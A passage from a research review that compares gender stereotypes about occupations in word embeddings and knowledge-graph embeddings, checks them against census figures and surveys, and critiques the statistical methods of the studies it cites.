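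Footballer and politician are also missing from Fisher and colleagues' Wikidata ranking, probably because their measure depends little on how many people hold an occupation, so the most common male jobs need not rank first. When Bourli applied the measure to religion, nationality and ethnicity in a Freebase extract, its correlations with the number of people in an occupation ranged from −0.28 to 0.19, whereas those for Bourli's own projection reached 0.73.

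The same problem affects a comparison by Das and colleagues, who took the 20 occupations with the largest recorded gender gaps in each of 13 places and looked up their positions in the embedding rankings. For each occupation they calculated

difference = 1 / rank by recorded gap − 1 / rank in the embedding

and then averaged the results. An occupation that falls from first to fourth place scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If all 20 occupations fell to the bottom of a very long list, the average would be about 0.18, the highest value possible. For men in the United States under TransE, the average was 0.18. None of the 20 can have been in TransE's top ten, since even one would have lowered the figure.

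Das and colleagues conclude that the embedding method alters the bias in the data. They found that occupations rank differently by the recorded gap than by the embedding measure. But the recorded gap depends heavily on an occupation's popularity and the embedding measure may not, so the rankings could differ because of the measures even if the vectors had preserved the recorded facts well.

### Why "actor" can lean female

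A job can lean female even if most of the people in it are men. In an example from Bourli, a graph contains 1,000 men and 100 women, and 90 of the men and 80 of the women hold a certain job. Men hold 53% of the positions, but 80% of the women have the job, compared with 9% of the men, so a woman in the graph is almost nine times as likely as a man to have it.

Bourli's equal number rule gives the job a score of (90 − 80) / 170, or 0.06, which is slightly male. The equal opportunity rule gives it 0.09 − 0.80, or −0.71, which is strongly female. The equal number rule is suitable for describing who does the job, but the equal opportunity rule better describes what a person's gender indicates about their likely occupation, which is closer to what a link-prediction model has to learn.

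This matters in practice for actors. In Bourli's copy of Wikidata, which has five men for every woman, the share of women who are actors is 15.6 percentage points higher than the share of men, the largest gap for any occupation in either direction. Yet men would be the majority of actors if more than 3.9% of men were actors. At exactly 3.9%, the graph would have about 65,000 actors of each gender.

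The graph studies are fairly consistent about actors once they account for the base rate. Actor is the most female occupation in Bourli's TransH ranking, and Du and colleagues report a group bias of −0.077 for it. Das and colleagues found actor, writer, singer and model near the top of the female occupations by recorded share in almost all of the 13 places they studied.

Fisher and colleagues rank memoirist 13th among the most female occupations under ComplEx, although Freebase has 30 female memoirists and 35 male ones. It is the only one of the 60 entries in their three female lists with more men than women.

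Word embeddings have no equivalent of this base rate, because a corpus does not list individual men and women with one job each. A score of zero on the she–he direction means that a word's vector is equally close to "she" and "he", not that equal numbers or equal shares of men and women do the job. The order of occupations is therefore easier to compare between text and graphs than the point at which "male" becomes "female".

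### Singer, animator, lawyer and secretary

Singer leans female in the recorded shares and in Bourli's TransH ranking. The analogies from news text offer some support, since they pair "she" with vocalist and "he" with guitarist, a pairing that seven of the ten workers called a stereotype. But Du and colleagues report a slightly male group bias of 0.015 for singer.

In Du and colleagues' data, singer has a male score and animator a slightly female one (−0.017), although men are 57% of the singers and 85% of the animators. Adjusting for the base rate does not explain this, because both occupations come from the same graph and singers have the higher share of women whatever base rate is used. The scores may instead reflect how varied the careers of the men and women in each occupation are, which also affects group bias. Both scores are small compared with those of nurse (−0.098) and soldier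 (0.087), so neither is good evidence of a stereotype.

The disagreement over lawyers is easier to settle. Lawyer leans male in Bourli's recorded facts and in Du and colleagues' individual bias scores. It came out as strongly female only when Fisher and colleagues compared Barack and Michelle Obama, a method they rejected as too noisy. In Fisher and colleagues' copy of Wikidata, 9% of lawyers are women, while women make up about 17% of all people in Bourli's copy.

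The findings conflict on secretary, which is on the male side in Sutton and colleagues' text ranking but among the 20 most female occupations in Freebase under TransE, with 43 women and 11 men. The likely cause is that the word has several meanings. Newswire articles often mention secretaries of state, defence secretaries and general secretaries, many of them men, and a fixed word vector combines these uses with the office job. The Freebase entity probably refers to office work.

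Sutton and colleagues' ranking is also less selective than it looks. A third of the occupations tested (21 of 62) appear at one end or the other, so some may have only a weak lean. Occupations close to the male words also tended to be close to the female words, with a correlation of 0.70. The ranking therefore depends on the difference between an occupation's closeness to the male words and its closeness to the female words, which may be small. This could be why supervisor and underwriter, which are not obvious female stereotypes, are on the female side.

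### Gendered job titles

Wikidata uses one entity, "actor", for both men and women. English text may call a woman an actor or an actress, so some of the evidence about women who act goes into the separate vector for "actress". Nine of the ten crowd workers called actress and actor an appropriate analogy, and none called it a stereotype. The word "actor" can therefore be more associated with men in a word embedding while the entity is more associated with women in a graph embedding, even if the text and the graph describe the same people.

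A researcher could combine the scores for "actor" and "actress" before comparing them with the graph, but the result would depend on how the two words were weighted. Suppose "actor" scores 0.1 towards male and "actress" scores 0.3 towards female. A simple average is 0.1 towards female. If "actor" is four times as frequent and the average is weighted by frequency, the result is 0.02 towards male.

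The problem is much larger in languages with grammatical gender. In Spanish, "enfermera" (nurse) occurs with feminine articles and adjectives, but so does "mesa" (table). A word embedding will pick up this grammatical pattern along with any stereotype about nursing. The text rankings in the table avoid most of this problem because they are all English. Wikidata avoids it too, because it attaches labels in different languages to the same entity.

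In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) try to separate grammatical gender from social gender in Spanish and French. They use language models in which a word's vector depends on its sentence. They put about 6,000 nouns for inanimate things in each language into neutral template sentences and average the vectors of the masculine and feminine nouns separately. The difference between the averages gives a direction for grammatical gender, since a table or a book has no social gender. Removing that direction should leave social associations in place.

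Xiao and Li used 100 pairs of job titles in each language, such as "profesor" and "profesora". The neutral templates produced a purer grammatical direction than natural sentences did, and averaging worked better than training a classifier to separate the nouns. They excluded titles with the same form for both genders, such as "periodista" (journalist), which would be the easiest to match with a graph because, like a Wikidata entity, they cover women and men under one name.

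### How much the overlap proves

A search of the preprint server arXiv found no study that measures the same list of occupations in both kinds of embedding. Existing datasets make such a study awkward because, as Du and colleagues found, the occupation categories in most of them, including one from research on word embeddings, did not match those in Freebase.

The published lists allow only a rough check. Six occupations appear under the same name in a text ranking and in a published list of gendered occupations from a graph: nurse, socialite, receptionist, architect, engineer and secretary. All except secretary are associated with the same gender in both. If text and graphs were unrelated, each occupation would have an even chance of agreeing, and at least five of the six would agree about 11% of the time. Adding three pairs with similar names (homemaker and homekeeper, stylist and hair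 stylist, surveyor and surveying) raises the agreement to eight of nine. At least eight would agree by chance about 2% of the time.

These figures suggest a real connection, but they depend on which names count as a match. Counting financier and banker as a match would add another agreement, and anyone looking for matches is more likely to notice pairs that agree. Some of the graph entries are examples that researchers chose to mention, and they may have preferred familiar stereotypes. The evidence supports the same gender lean in text and graphs for a small group of occupations, but not an estimate of how closely the two agree across occupations in general.

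A direct test would use only jobs that have one clear meaning in text and one entity in the graph, and would exclude those gendered by definition. Researchers could score each job's gender association in both and correlate the two rankings. They would need several models on each side to know how much disagreement to expect from training alone. Two word embeddings trained on different texts ranked occupations with a correlation of 0.81, so a much lower correlation between text and a graph would be meaningful only if rankings from different graph models correlated about that well.

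## Agreement with employment figures, opinion and national differences

Researchers have checked both kinds of embedding against employment statistics, so the two can be compared indirectly. In American and British data, both correlate moderately to strongly with the share of women or men in each occupation, but the figures are too rough to show which matches the workforce more closely. Comparisons between countries are much less reliable. The most striking result from knowledge-graph embeddings, a divide between the Global North and the Global South, may mainly reflect how many occupations Wikidata records for each country.

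### Word embeddings and the workforce

Caliskan and colleagues compared their single-word scores with American labour figures, which later researchers reused. *The Birth of Bias* (2022), a case study of an English language model, applies the figures to a list of 54 occupations.

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, made a similar comparison with US census data. They average the vectors of words for women, such as "she" and "female", do the same for men, and measure how far an occupation lies from each average:

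score = distance from the men's average − distance from the women's average

An occupation that is 1.15 from the men's average and 1.10 from the women's has a score of 0.05, which leans female. (The article's text subtracts in the opposite order, which would make female occupations negative, but its results treat positive scores as female.)

In the Google News vectors, the scores had an r² of 0.499 with the relative share of women in each occupation in 2015, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.71. The published p-value implies a sample of at least about 60 occupations. Among professional occupations alone, such as nurse, engineer and judge, the correlation was 0.77. Midwife, which stood out in the analogy tests, is missing because the 2015 figures had no entry for it.

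Sutton and colleagues compared their 62 occupations with British statistics on the proportion of men in each job. The correlation was 0.57 (r² = 0.32). They included only jobs with reliable statistics and a one-word name, which excluded titles such as "interior designer".

### Freebase and the workforce

The main comparison for a knowledge graph comes from Du and colleagues, who used 2018 US census data. They built their own dataset because existing ones, such as Garg and colleagues' data and a dataset from Du, Wu and Lan's 2019 study of human word associations, did not fit Freebase's occupation categories.

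Du and colleagues matched census categories to Freebase occupations by hand, and one category could match several occupations. A census category that covers both musicians and singers, for example, might supply the same figure for two Freebase occupations, which would then not be independent evidence. They do not state how many occupations they matched, but their correlations and p-values imply about 38.

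Group bias, the gap in average error between an occupation's women and men, had a correlation of 0.668 with the census figures. The correlation was 0.610 for individual bias, which estimates the effect of changing one person's recorded gender, and 0.590 for an adaptation of Fisher and colleagues' measure. The last two figures come from averaging women and men separately. With plain averages, they were 0.480 and 0.470.

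These results do not show whether the embedding matches the workforce any better than a simple count of the men and women in Freebase would. Correlating Freebase's gender ratios directly with the census would have answered this. Du and colleagues publish the numbers of men and women for six occupations (soldier, engineer, singer, animator, model and nurse), and across these, group bias correlates at 0.87 with the recorded share of men. They chose the six as illustrations, so the figure may not hold for other occupations, but it suggests that the agreement with the census comes largely from the gender ratios already in the graph.

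### Why the correlations cannot be ranked

The table lists the main results. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each correlation, assuming the stated number of occupations are independent.

| Measure | Workforce | Occupations | Correlation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues: Google News | US, 2015 | 60 or more | 0.71 | 0.56 to 0.81 |
| Sutton and colleagues: Wikipedia and newswire | UK | 62 | 0.57 | 0.37 to 0.72 |
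| Du and colleagues: group bias in Freebase | US, 2018 | about 38 | 0.67 | 0.44 to 0.81 |
| Du and colleagues: individual bias in Freebase | US, 2018 | about 38 | 0.61 | 0.36 to 0.78 |
| Du and colleagues: adapted Fisher measure in Freebase | US, 2018 | about 38 | 0.59 | 0.33 to 0.77 |

All the intervals overlap, so sampling error alone could explain the order. Even the three Freebase measures, which use the same occupations, are too close to rank with confidence.

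The choice of occupations also affects the correlation. A correlation is easier to obtain from a list that ranges from mostly male jobs, such as carpenter, to mostly female ones, such as nurse, than from a list of jobs with a fairly even mix of men and women. The 400-person minimum for the Freebase occupations favours jobs that make people famous, whereas a word embedding can include any job with a common name.

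The studies also express the workforce figures differently. Garg and colleagues use a difference in percentages. Du and colleagues describe their figure as a log proportion, but their printed formula, p / (1 − p), where p is the share of men, has no logarithm. The logarithm makes a large difference at the extremes. The printed formula gives 9 for an occupation that is 90% male and 99 for one that is 99% male, while the logarithms are 2.2 and 4.6.

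Suppose four occupations are 10%, 50%, 90% and 99% male, and an embedding gives them scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The scores have a correlation of 0.97 with the percentages, almost exactly 1 with the logarithms and 0.82 with the values from the printed formula. The embedding and the workforce are the same in all three cases, but the correlations differ by more than the highest and lowest figures in the table do.

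### Description or stereotype

Stereotypes about jobs tend to follow who does them, so a high correlation with employment figures does not show that an embedding describes the workforce accurately. If most nurses are women, a reporter who describes real nurses and a novelist who assumes that nurses are women will both put "nurse" near "she".

Correlation also does not measure exaggeration. Suppose women make up 40%, 50% and 60% of three occupations. Embedding scores of −1, 0 and 1 correlate perfectly with those figures, and so do scores of −10, 0 and 10. Garg and colleagues conclude that their scores match the size as well as the direction of each occupation's gender gap. But the scores have no natural unit, and the regression converts them to percentages at whatever rate fits best, so it cannot detect an exaggeration that applies equally to every job.

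Du and colleagues treat agreement with the census as evidence that their measures of bias are valid. This makes sense if "bias" means any association between gender and work, but less sense if it means a distortion. By this test, an ideal measure would simply reproduce the employment figures, and if the model linked an occupation to women more than its staffing justifies, that would count as measurement error rather than bias.

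Opinion surveys are a better test of whether embeddings contain stereotypes. *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?* (2020) compares embedding measures with surveys from several sources. The measures correctly ranked 82.1% of the beliefs from Bolukbasi and colleagues' work and 74.9% of those collected for the paper. These figures are optimistic because they come from the best embedding measure for each source and type of belief.

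Accuracy was almost perfect for the most extreme beliefs and varied much more for those near the middle. The researchers conclude that embeddings capture the beliefs people hold most strongly and agree on most. However, part of the pattern may result from how occupations are spaced on the scale. An occupation that nearly everyone calls female is far from most others, so a small error will not change its rank, but the same error could change the rank of an occupation in the middle, which has close neighbours on both sides. The factors the researchers examined, including distance from the middle, explained only about a third of the variation in accuracy.

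Garg and colleagues also used surveys from 1977 and 1990, which covered character rather than work. People rated adjectives such as "headstrong" and "fickle" for their association with men or women. For 230 of these adjectives, the ratings had a correlation of at least 0.31 with scores from word vectors trained on text of the same decade. This supports the view that word vectors absorb opinions, since no census measures such traits.

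Neither survey comparison separates belief from employment for the same jobs. Doing so would require occupations where the two differ, such as a trade that people imagine as male although half its workers are women. If the trade's vector leaned male, the text would be reflecting the belief. A graph could be tested the same way, but the results would also have to be compared with the graph's own records, because the famous members of a profession can have a different gender balance from both the workforce and public opinion.

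### A century of American and Japanese text

Historical embeddings offer another test, because the workforce changed during the twentieth century. Garg and colleagues used a separate embedding for each decade from 1910 to 1990, built from collections of American English. The scores correlated significantly with census figures in every decade, with a correlation of at least 0.35.

The relationship was also fairly stable, with a given score corresponding to roughly the same share of women whichever decade the text came from. A single regression line for all the decades had an r² of 0.236, and letting the line shift from one period to the next raised this only to 0.298. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average score moved towards women as their share of these occupations grew. This is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each decade, because any two quantities that rise steadily over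 the same 40 years will appear related.

Occupations with equal numbers of men and women were still closer to the male words in every decade. The same was true in the Google News vectors, but the difference was very small. Part of the difference could come from older writers' use of "he" for people in general, and part from the tendency of skip-gram vectors to place common words closer to male words, which Valentini and Fernandez Slezak found even in shuffled text.

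In *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*, Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained a skip-gram model on Japanese books and magazines for each year of the century. They calculated WEAT association scores for 18 occupations, where positive values indicate a female association, and compared the scores with the national census. Across all occupations and years, the correlation was 0.364 (p = 0.001).

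That p-value is too low. It implies about 80 data points, but these are repeated measurements of the same 18 occupations, so they are far from independent. With 18 independent points, a correlation of 0.364 would have a p-value of about 0.14, which is not significant. The correct p-value probably lies between the two.

The list is also lopsided, as it includes stonemason, plasterer, ship captain and stationmaster but not nurse or teacher. Its clearest female occupation is geisha, which is female by definition. Sakai and colleagues removed explicitly gendered words such as "housewife" from their list of words about the home but kept geisha among the occupations. Recalculating the correlation without geisha would show how much of the result depends on that one word.

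Sakai and colleagues hypothesized that changes in the scores follow changes in the workforce. The pooled correlation does not test this directly, since it would be positive if geisha always scored higher than lawyer and neither score ever changed. When they looked at each occupation separately, none of the correlations was significant, which they attribute to having so few census readings (nine at most).

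Words about work and politics became more male between 1900 and 1944 and more female between 1946 and 1998, while words about the home showed no significant trend in either period. The average for the 18 occupations was flat before the war and rose by about 0.0002 a year afterwards, or 0.01 over the postwar period. The timing fits both the reforms of the American-led occupation, which gave women the vote and legal equality at work, and the end of wartime censorship and militarist publishing. Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the possible causes.

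The source material has further limitations. The collection contains only works whose copyright has expired, so it shrinks sharply from about 1970, and the quality of each year's vectors depends strongly on the amount of text. Judging by the authors' names, men wrote between 66% and 92% of the books in any year.

Graph researchers could make a similar comparison by grouping people by date of birth. Das and Soni divided the people in Wikidata into young and old, but they studied age as an alternative to gender, so their results do not show whether any occupation became less male or less female from one generation to the next.

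### English tweets from 99 countries

*Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, 2019) compares gender bias in word embeddings across places. The researchers trained separate word2vec vectors on English-language tweets from 2018 for 99 countries, the 50 American states and Washington, D.C. They then projected themed groups of words onto a gender direction and compared the averages with official statistics on gender gaps.

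Countries where words about government leaned more female tended to have smaller gender gaps in political power (r² = 0.28). The gender lean of workplace words also correlated with women's position in professional and technical jobs (r² = 0.27). The strongest result in the United States was that women earned less relative to men where words such as "dangerous" and "toxic" leaned more female (r² = 0.51).

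With dozens of combinations of word groups and statistics, some would match by chance. To check for this, Friedman and colleagues ran four random groups of words through the same procedure, and none exceeded 0.09. The government and workplace results are well above that. However, the procedure uses a fifth of the countries to select the most useful words in each group, then measures the fit across all the countries, including that fifth. Four random groups are also a small sample for estimating how high a result chance can produce.

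The training method changed the size of the effects but not their direction. In a version of the test that used every state to select the words, the r² between the pay gap and the words about danger was 0.61 with skip-gram, 0.38 with FastText (which builds a word's vector from fragments of its spelling), 0.37 with the bag-of-words version of word2vec and 0.30 with GloVe, all trained on the same tweets. Friedman and colleagues used skip-gram for all their other tests because it gave the highest figures, so their headline results are probably somewhat high.

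The study does not score individual occupations, so it cannot show whether nursing, for example, is more strongly associated with women in one country's tweets than in another's. It also uses only English tweets, which is a serious problem outside English-speaking countries because people who tweet in English from Japan or Brazil are unlikely to be typical of either place. The amount of text varied from 98,000 tweets for Mauritius to a cap of 10 million for the largest countries.

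### Wikidata in 13 places

Das and colleagues asked whether the occupations that a graph model ranks as most male or most female differ across 13 countries and regions. The TransE and ComplEx rankings differed even more in the top 20 than in the top 80. For France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, the two models' lists of the 20 most male occupations shared no occupations.

They also compared the places with each other using a single algorithm. The table gives the average overlap between one place's top 20 and another's, calculated from their results for each place.

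| Algorithm | Most male | Most female |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| ComplEx | 0.16 | 0.22 |

An overlap of 0.44 means that two lists of 20 share about 12 occupations, and 0.16 means that they share between five and six. Female occupations recur more than male ones under both algorithms, as they did between Wikidata and Freebase. Das and colleagues say that ComplEx is less sensitive to the choice of place than the other algorithm, but their own figures suggest that it is more sensitive.

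They attribute the differences between places to culture. Culture cannot explain the differences in ComplEx if they applied the measure as they describe it. All 13 places share one set of vectors, and the measure does not depend on the person in ComplEx, so the rankings can differ only because some occupations are missing from some places' lists.

For example, suppose the most male occupations overall are, in order, sitarist, bhikkhu (a Buddhist monk), engineer and banker. If India's list lacks bhikkhu and Japan's lacks sitarist, India's top two are sitarist and engineer, while Japan's are bhikkhu and engineer. The overlap is only a third, although the model treats every occupation identically in both countries. Das and colleagues include sitarist and bhikkhu among their examples of ComplEx's sensitivity to local culture.

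The same effect is larger for Kenya, which has the lowest average overlap with the other places in every column. Kenya has only 100 eligible occupations, compared with 1,886 for the United States, so many of the occupations in the American top 20 could not have appeared in Kenya's.

Under the version of TransE that Das and colleagues used, the change in score depends on the person, so real differences between countries are possible. Yet the places look more alike under this algorithm. A fair comparison would include only occupations that every place has. The recorded facts suggest broad agreement between places. When occupations are ranked by the gap in recorded shares, footballer, soldier, politician and cricketer are near the top of the male occupations almost everywhere.

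### Accuracy for women and men in 21 places

Das and Soni instead measured how accurately a model recognises the people in each occupation. They divided Wikidata into 21 countries and regions and hid the occupations of half the people in each job. They then trained an embedding on the remaining data and used it to train a classifier to decide whether a person has a given occupation. They tested the classifier on a fifth of the cases.

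They repeated this with four algorithms: TransE, DistMult, CompGCN (a neural network that combines information from an entity's neighbours) and GeKC (a recent method that turns graph embeddings into generative models). The table gives the average true positive rate, which is the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly assigned to it.

| Algorithm | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
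| TransE | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| DistMult | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| CompGCN | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GeKC | 0.90 | 0.81 |

On average, the classifier was slightly to moderately better at recognising men than women under three of the algorithms, with no difference under CompGCN.

The labels for individual occupations are harder to interpret. Das and Soni call an occupation male-biased if its true positive rate is higher for men, which is not the same as associating the job with men. Suppose a country's test data contain 10 male and 90 female nurses, and the classifier finds all 10 men and 81 of the women. Nursing is then "male-biased" because the true positive rate is 100% for men and 90% for women, although 89% of the nurses the classifier finds are women. The two can coincide, since *Bias in Bios* (2019), a study of occupation prediction from text, found that differences in true positive rates correlate with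 the existing gender imbalance in occupations, but this has to be shown for each dataset.

Some Wikidata labels suggest that it does not hold there. Film actor is labelled neutral in Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Mexico and South Africa, but acting has the largest female lean of any occupation in Bourli's recorded shares.

Das and Soni compare false positive rates only when the two true positive rates are equal. The false positive rate is the share of people without the job whom the classifier assigns to it. It is closer to the ordinary meaning of association than the true positive rate, because it shows whether the model tends to give the job to men who don't hold it.

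### How small occupations distort the labels

An occupation qualified if it had at least two men and two women in a given country. For an occupation of that minimum size, hiding half the people hides one man and one woman. The test set contains a fifth of the hidden cases, so it has an average of 0.2 men and 0.2 women from each such occupation. Most occupations of that size therefore cannot have a meaningful rate for either gender.

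An occupation with ten men and ten women would have about one of each in the test set. If the classifier correctly identifies the occupation of 90% of people regardless of gender, there is an 18% chance that it will be right about one of the two and wrong about the other. The occupation would then show a gender gap of 100 percentage points, and the direction of the gap would be random.

Gaps between men and women are noisy even for large occupations. With 200 men and 200 women, about 20 of each would be in the test set, and chance alone would produce gaps with a standard deviation of 9 to 10 percentage points, compared with an average gap of 4 points under TransE. Few occupations in a single country are likely to have 200 people of the rarer gender, since Fisher and colleagues counted only 212 male nurses in their entire copy of Wikidata.

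Das and Soni set a threshold to exclude small gaps, but the one for gender is low, at the mean gap minus one standard deviation. If gaps averaged 10 points with a standard deviation of 8, any gap of at least 2 points would count as a bias. For age they used the mean plus one standard deviation, which would be 18 points in the same example. A confidence interval for each occupation's gap would be a better safeguard than either rule.

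### The Global North and South clusters

Das and Soni then counted, for each place, how many occupations were neutral and how many were male-biased or female-biased by true positive rate and by false positive rate. A clustering program grouped places whose five counts were similar. Das and Soni report that the groups correspond to the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) and the Global South under all four algorithms.

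The counts are totals, not percentages, so a country with 1,000 eligible occupations will have larger counts than one with 200, even if the proportions are identical. Unless the clustering method corrected for this, it could group countries by how many occupations were recorded for them.

The earlier study of 13 places reports the number of occupations in each, which allows a rough check. Twelve of those places are also in the newer study. The rules for including an occupation differ slightly, but the places should rank in a similar order. The table gives each place's cluster under each algorithm. Das and Soni interpret cluster 1 as part of the Global North under every algorithm. They interpret cluster 2 as part of the North under TransE and DistMult but as the South under CompGCN and GeKC, and cluster 3 as the South.

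| Place | Occupations | TransE | DistMult | CompGCN | GeKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,886 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 1,272 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Germany | 1,183 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 1,153 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 746 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 683 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Russia | 676 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Brazil | 527 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| India | 430 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
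| Argentina | 420 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| South Africa | 290 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Arabian Peninsula | 200 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

With CompGCN, every place with more than 500 occupations is in cluster 1 and every place with fewer is in cluster 2. The DistMult clusters would also divide exactly by number of occupations if India and Argentina, which differ by ten occupations, swapped clusters. The TransE and GeKC clusters match the number of occupations less closely, mainly because of Argentina.

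Countries outside the table also fit an explanation based on size. New Zealand and South Korea are rich, but CompGCN and GeKC both put them in the southern cluster. CompGCN also puts Israel there, and GeKC also puts Spain there.

Das and Soni support their interpretation with national statistics. Under TransE, for instance, average income per person is about $45,000 in the first cluster and $12,000 in the third. But richer countries also tend to have more people and occupations in Wikidata, so the income gap fits either explanation. Their measure of similarity within clusters is more informative because it uses cosines, which ignore the size of the counts and compare only their proportions. Under TransE, the similarity is 0.35 in the first cluster, compared with 0.99 and 0.87 in the others. The eleven countries in the main northern cluster therefore have little in common in the balance of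 their biases.

An easy remedy would be to divide each place's counts by its number of occupations before clustering. A stricter test would sample the same number of people and occupations from every place.

The evidence that some occupations reverse their gender bias between North and South is no more convincing. Das and Soni list jobs that are male-biased in the North and female-biased in the South, and jobs with the opposite pattern. Under TransE, physician, businessperson and photographer are on both lists. Swimmer is female-biased in the North under TransE but male-biased there under CompGCN and GeKC.

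From these lists they suggest that intellectual jobs lean male in the North and female in the South, and that physical jobs lean the other way. Yet under TransE the supposedly physical list includes lawyer, scientist, sociologist and university teacher, and the intellectual list includes athlete. They also infer which kinds of work women and men do in each part of the world, but a true positive rate only measures how well a classifier recognises the people already in a job. If the number of women in that job doubled and the classifier recognised them equally well, the rate would not change.

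## Predicting occupations from graphs, from text and from both

A model can predict a person's occupation from a biography, from the facts in a knowledge graph or from both, so this task allows a closer comparison of text and graphs than lists of gendered occupations do. When classifiers use online biographies, they identify mostly male occupations correctly less often for women than for men, and the gap tends to grow with the gender imbalance in the occupation. The graph studies show no clear pattern of this kind. One study found more gender bias after adding a language model to a graph, but its graph-only models were too inaccurate for a meaningful comparison.

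### Three kinds of parity

Most of these studies use measures from research on fairness in machine learning. Suppose a model has to pick out the engineers among 100 men and 50 women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People in the test | 100 | 50 |
| Actual engineers | 50 | 8 |
| Predicted engineers | 40 | 10 |
| Correct predictions | 30 | 6 |

Demographic parity requires the model to predict the occupation at the same rate for both genders, whether or not the predictions are correct. Here it predicts "engineer" for 40% of the men and 20% of the women, a gap of 0.20. Predictive parity requires equal precision, the share of predictions that are correct. Precision is 75% for men (30 of 40) and 60% for women (6 of 10). Equality of opportunity requires equal true positive rates, or recall. Recall is 60% for men (30 of 50) and 75% for women (6 of 8), so the same predictions favour men on precision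 and women on recall.

A model can have a demographic parity gap without making any errors. Half of the men in the example are engineers, compared with 16% of the women, so a perfect model would have a gap of 0.34.

### Occupations from biographies

*Bias in Bios* uses 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. The researchers identified each person's gender from the pronouns. They removed each biography's opening sentence, which states the person's job, and trained classifiers to predict the job from the rest. They compared three approaches: a "bag of words" that records only which words occur, an average of pre-trained word vectors, and a neural network that processes the word vectors in order.

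The gender gap for each occupation is the women's true positive rate minus the men's. The table shows how strongly this gap correlated with the share of women in the occupation, before and after first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" were deleted.

| Input | With gender words | Without gender words |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

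Women are 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The bag-of-words classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones, so women were 11.6% of the surgeons it correctly identified. A recruiter who relied on it would see the profession as more male than it is. In a simulation of repeated selection, where only the people correctly identified in one round entered the next, the minority's share kept shrinking.

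Base rates can produce this pattern even if the classifier uses gender in a statistically sensible way. About 15% of the surgeons in these biographies are women, compared with 49% of the physicians, based on counts in Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*. (The table's male and female headings are reversed, since it lists 17,263 men and 1,738 women as nurses.) Suppose the rest of a biography makes surgeon and physician equally likely. The word "she" lowers the chance of surgeon to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.49), or 23%, while "he" raises it to about 63%. The classifier then picks physician for the woman and surgeon for the man, so it misclassifies every female surgeon with a biography like this.

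The associations already present in word embeddings are probably not the main cause, because the bag-of-words classifier uses no pre-trained vectors and its gaps follow the gender balance just as closely. It must have learned the pattern from the biographies and their job labels.

The classifier that averaged word vectors was the most sensitive to gender words. When the researchers removed first names and swapped the other gender words, its predicted occupation changed for 12.2% of biographies, compared with 5.5% for the bag-of-words classifier and 4.6% for the neural network. Some of the changes reflected gender stereotypes. Of the female rappers whom the bag-of-words classifier recognised only after the swap, it had previously classified 14.7% as models.

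Deleting the gender words narrowed the gaps with little loss of accuracy, but the remaining words still indicated gender. On a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, a neural network predicted the subject's gender correctly 68% of the time without names or pronouns. "Women", "husband" and "mother" were among the most useful words for this prediction. Pre-trained word embeddings can also reintroduce the deleted information. A network trained without the word "she" still gave it a lot of weight when it appeared in the test biographies, which the researchers attribute to the embeddings.

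### Occupations from four graph embeddings

Keidar and colleagues also applied demographic and predictive parity to their four embeddings of a Freebase extract. They trained a classifier to sort people's vectors into the five most common professions and "other". For each measure, they summed the gaps between women and men across these categories. The table shows the results beside the average of Fisher and colleagues' score, which measures how a small move towards one gender changes the scores of occupations.

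| Embedding | Demographic parity gap | Predictive parity gap | Fisher's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.127 | 0.037 | 1.566 |
| ComplEx | 0.177 | 0.008 | 0.047 |
| DistMult | 0.191 | 0.012 | 0.208 |
| RotatE | 0.182 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The demographic parity gaps for gender are modest. A total gap of 0.18 means that 9% of the women would need a different predicted profession for their distribution to match the men's. The gaps for nationality are larger in every embedding, from 0.277 to 0.361.

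The predictive parity figures are harder to interpret. Keidar and colleagues describe the measure as a comparison of precision, but their printed formula is for recall. The classifier was also right only about half the time, and its average recall over the six categories was between 33% and 36%, compared with 17% for random guessing. A classifier that misses most of the people in a profession can easily miss women and men at similar rates.

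Fisher's score depends on the scale of each embedding, so it is a poor way to compare embedding types. TransE has the highest Fisher's score and the smallest demographic parity gap.

The professions with the most extreme Fisher's scores also differ between embeddings. "Model" and "pin-up model" are the two most female professions in TransE, DistMult and RotatE, but in ComplEx the two most female are television producer and comedian. The most male profession in ComplEx is football player, whereas cinematographer is the most or second most male in the other three. The ComplEx list deserves little trust, because Keidar and colleagues report that the correct answer came first in 18.3% of ComplEx's link-prediction tests and was in the top ten in exactly the same percentage. Either the embedding had an odd flaw or the table has an error.

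### Adding a language model to the graph

In *Model-Agnostic Bias Measurement in Link Prediction*, Schwertmann, Kannan Ravi and de Melo (2023) compared models that learn only from a graph with a model that also uses text. They started from Wikidata5M, an extract of Wikidata that pairs each entity with the opening section of its Wikipedia article. The extract has almost no gender entries for people, so they added these from a 2022 copy of Wikidata. They kept only facts about humans, randomly sampled 3.1 million of them, and used 90% for training, 5% for tuning and 5% for testing.

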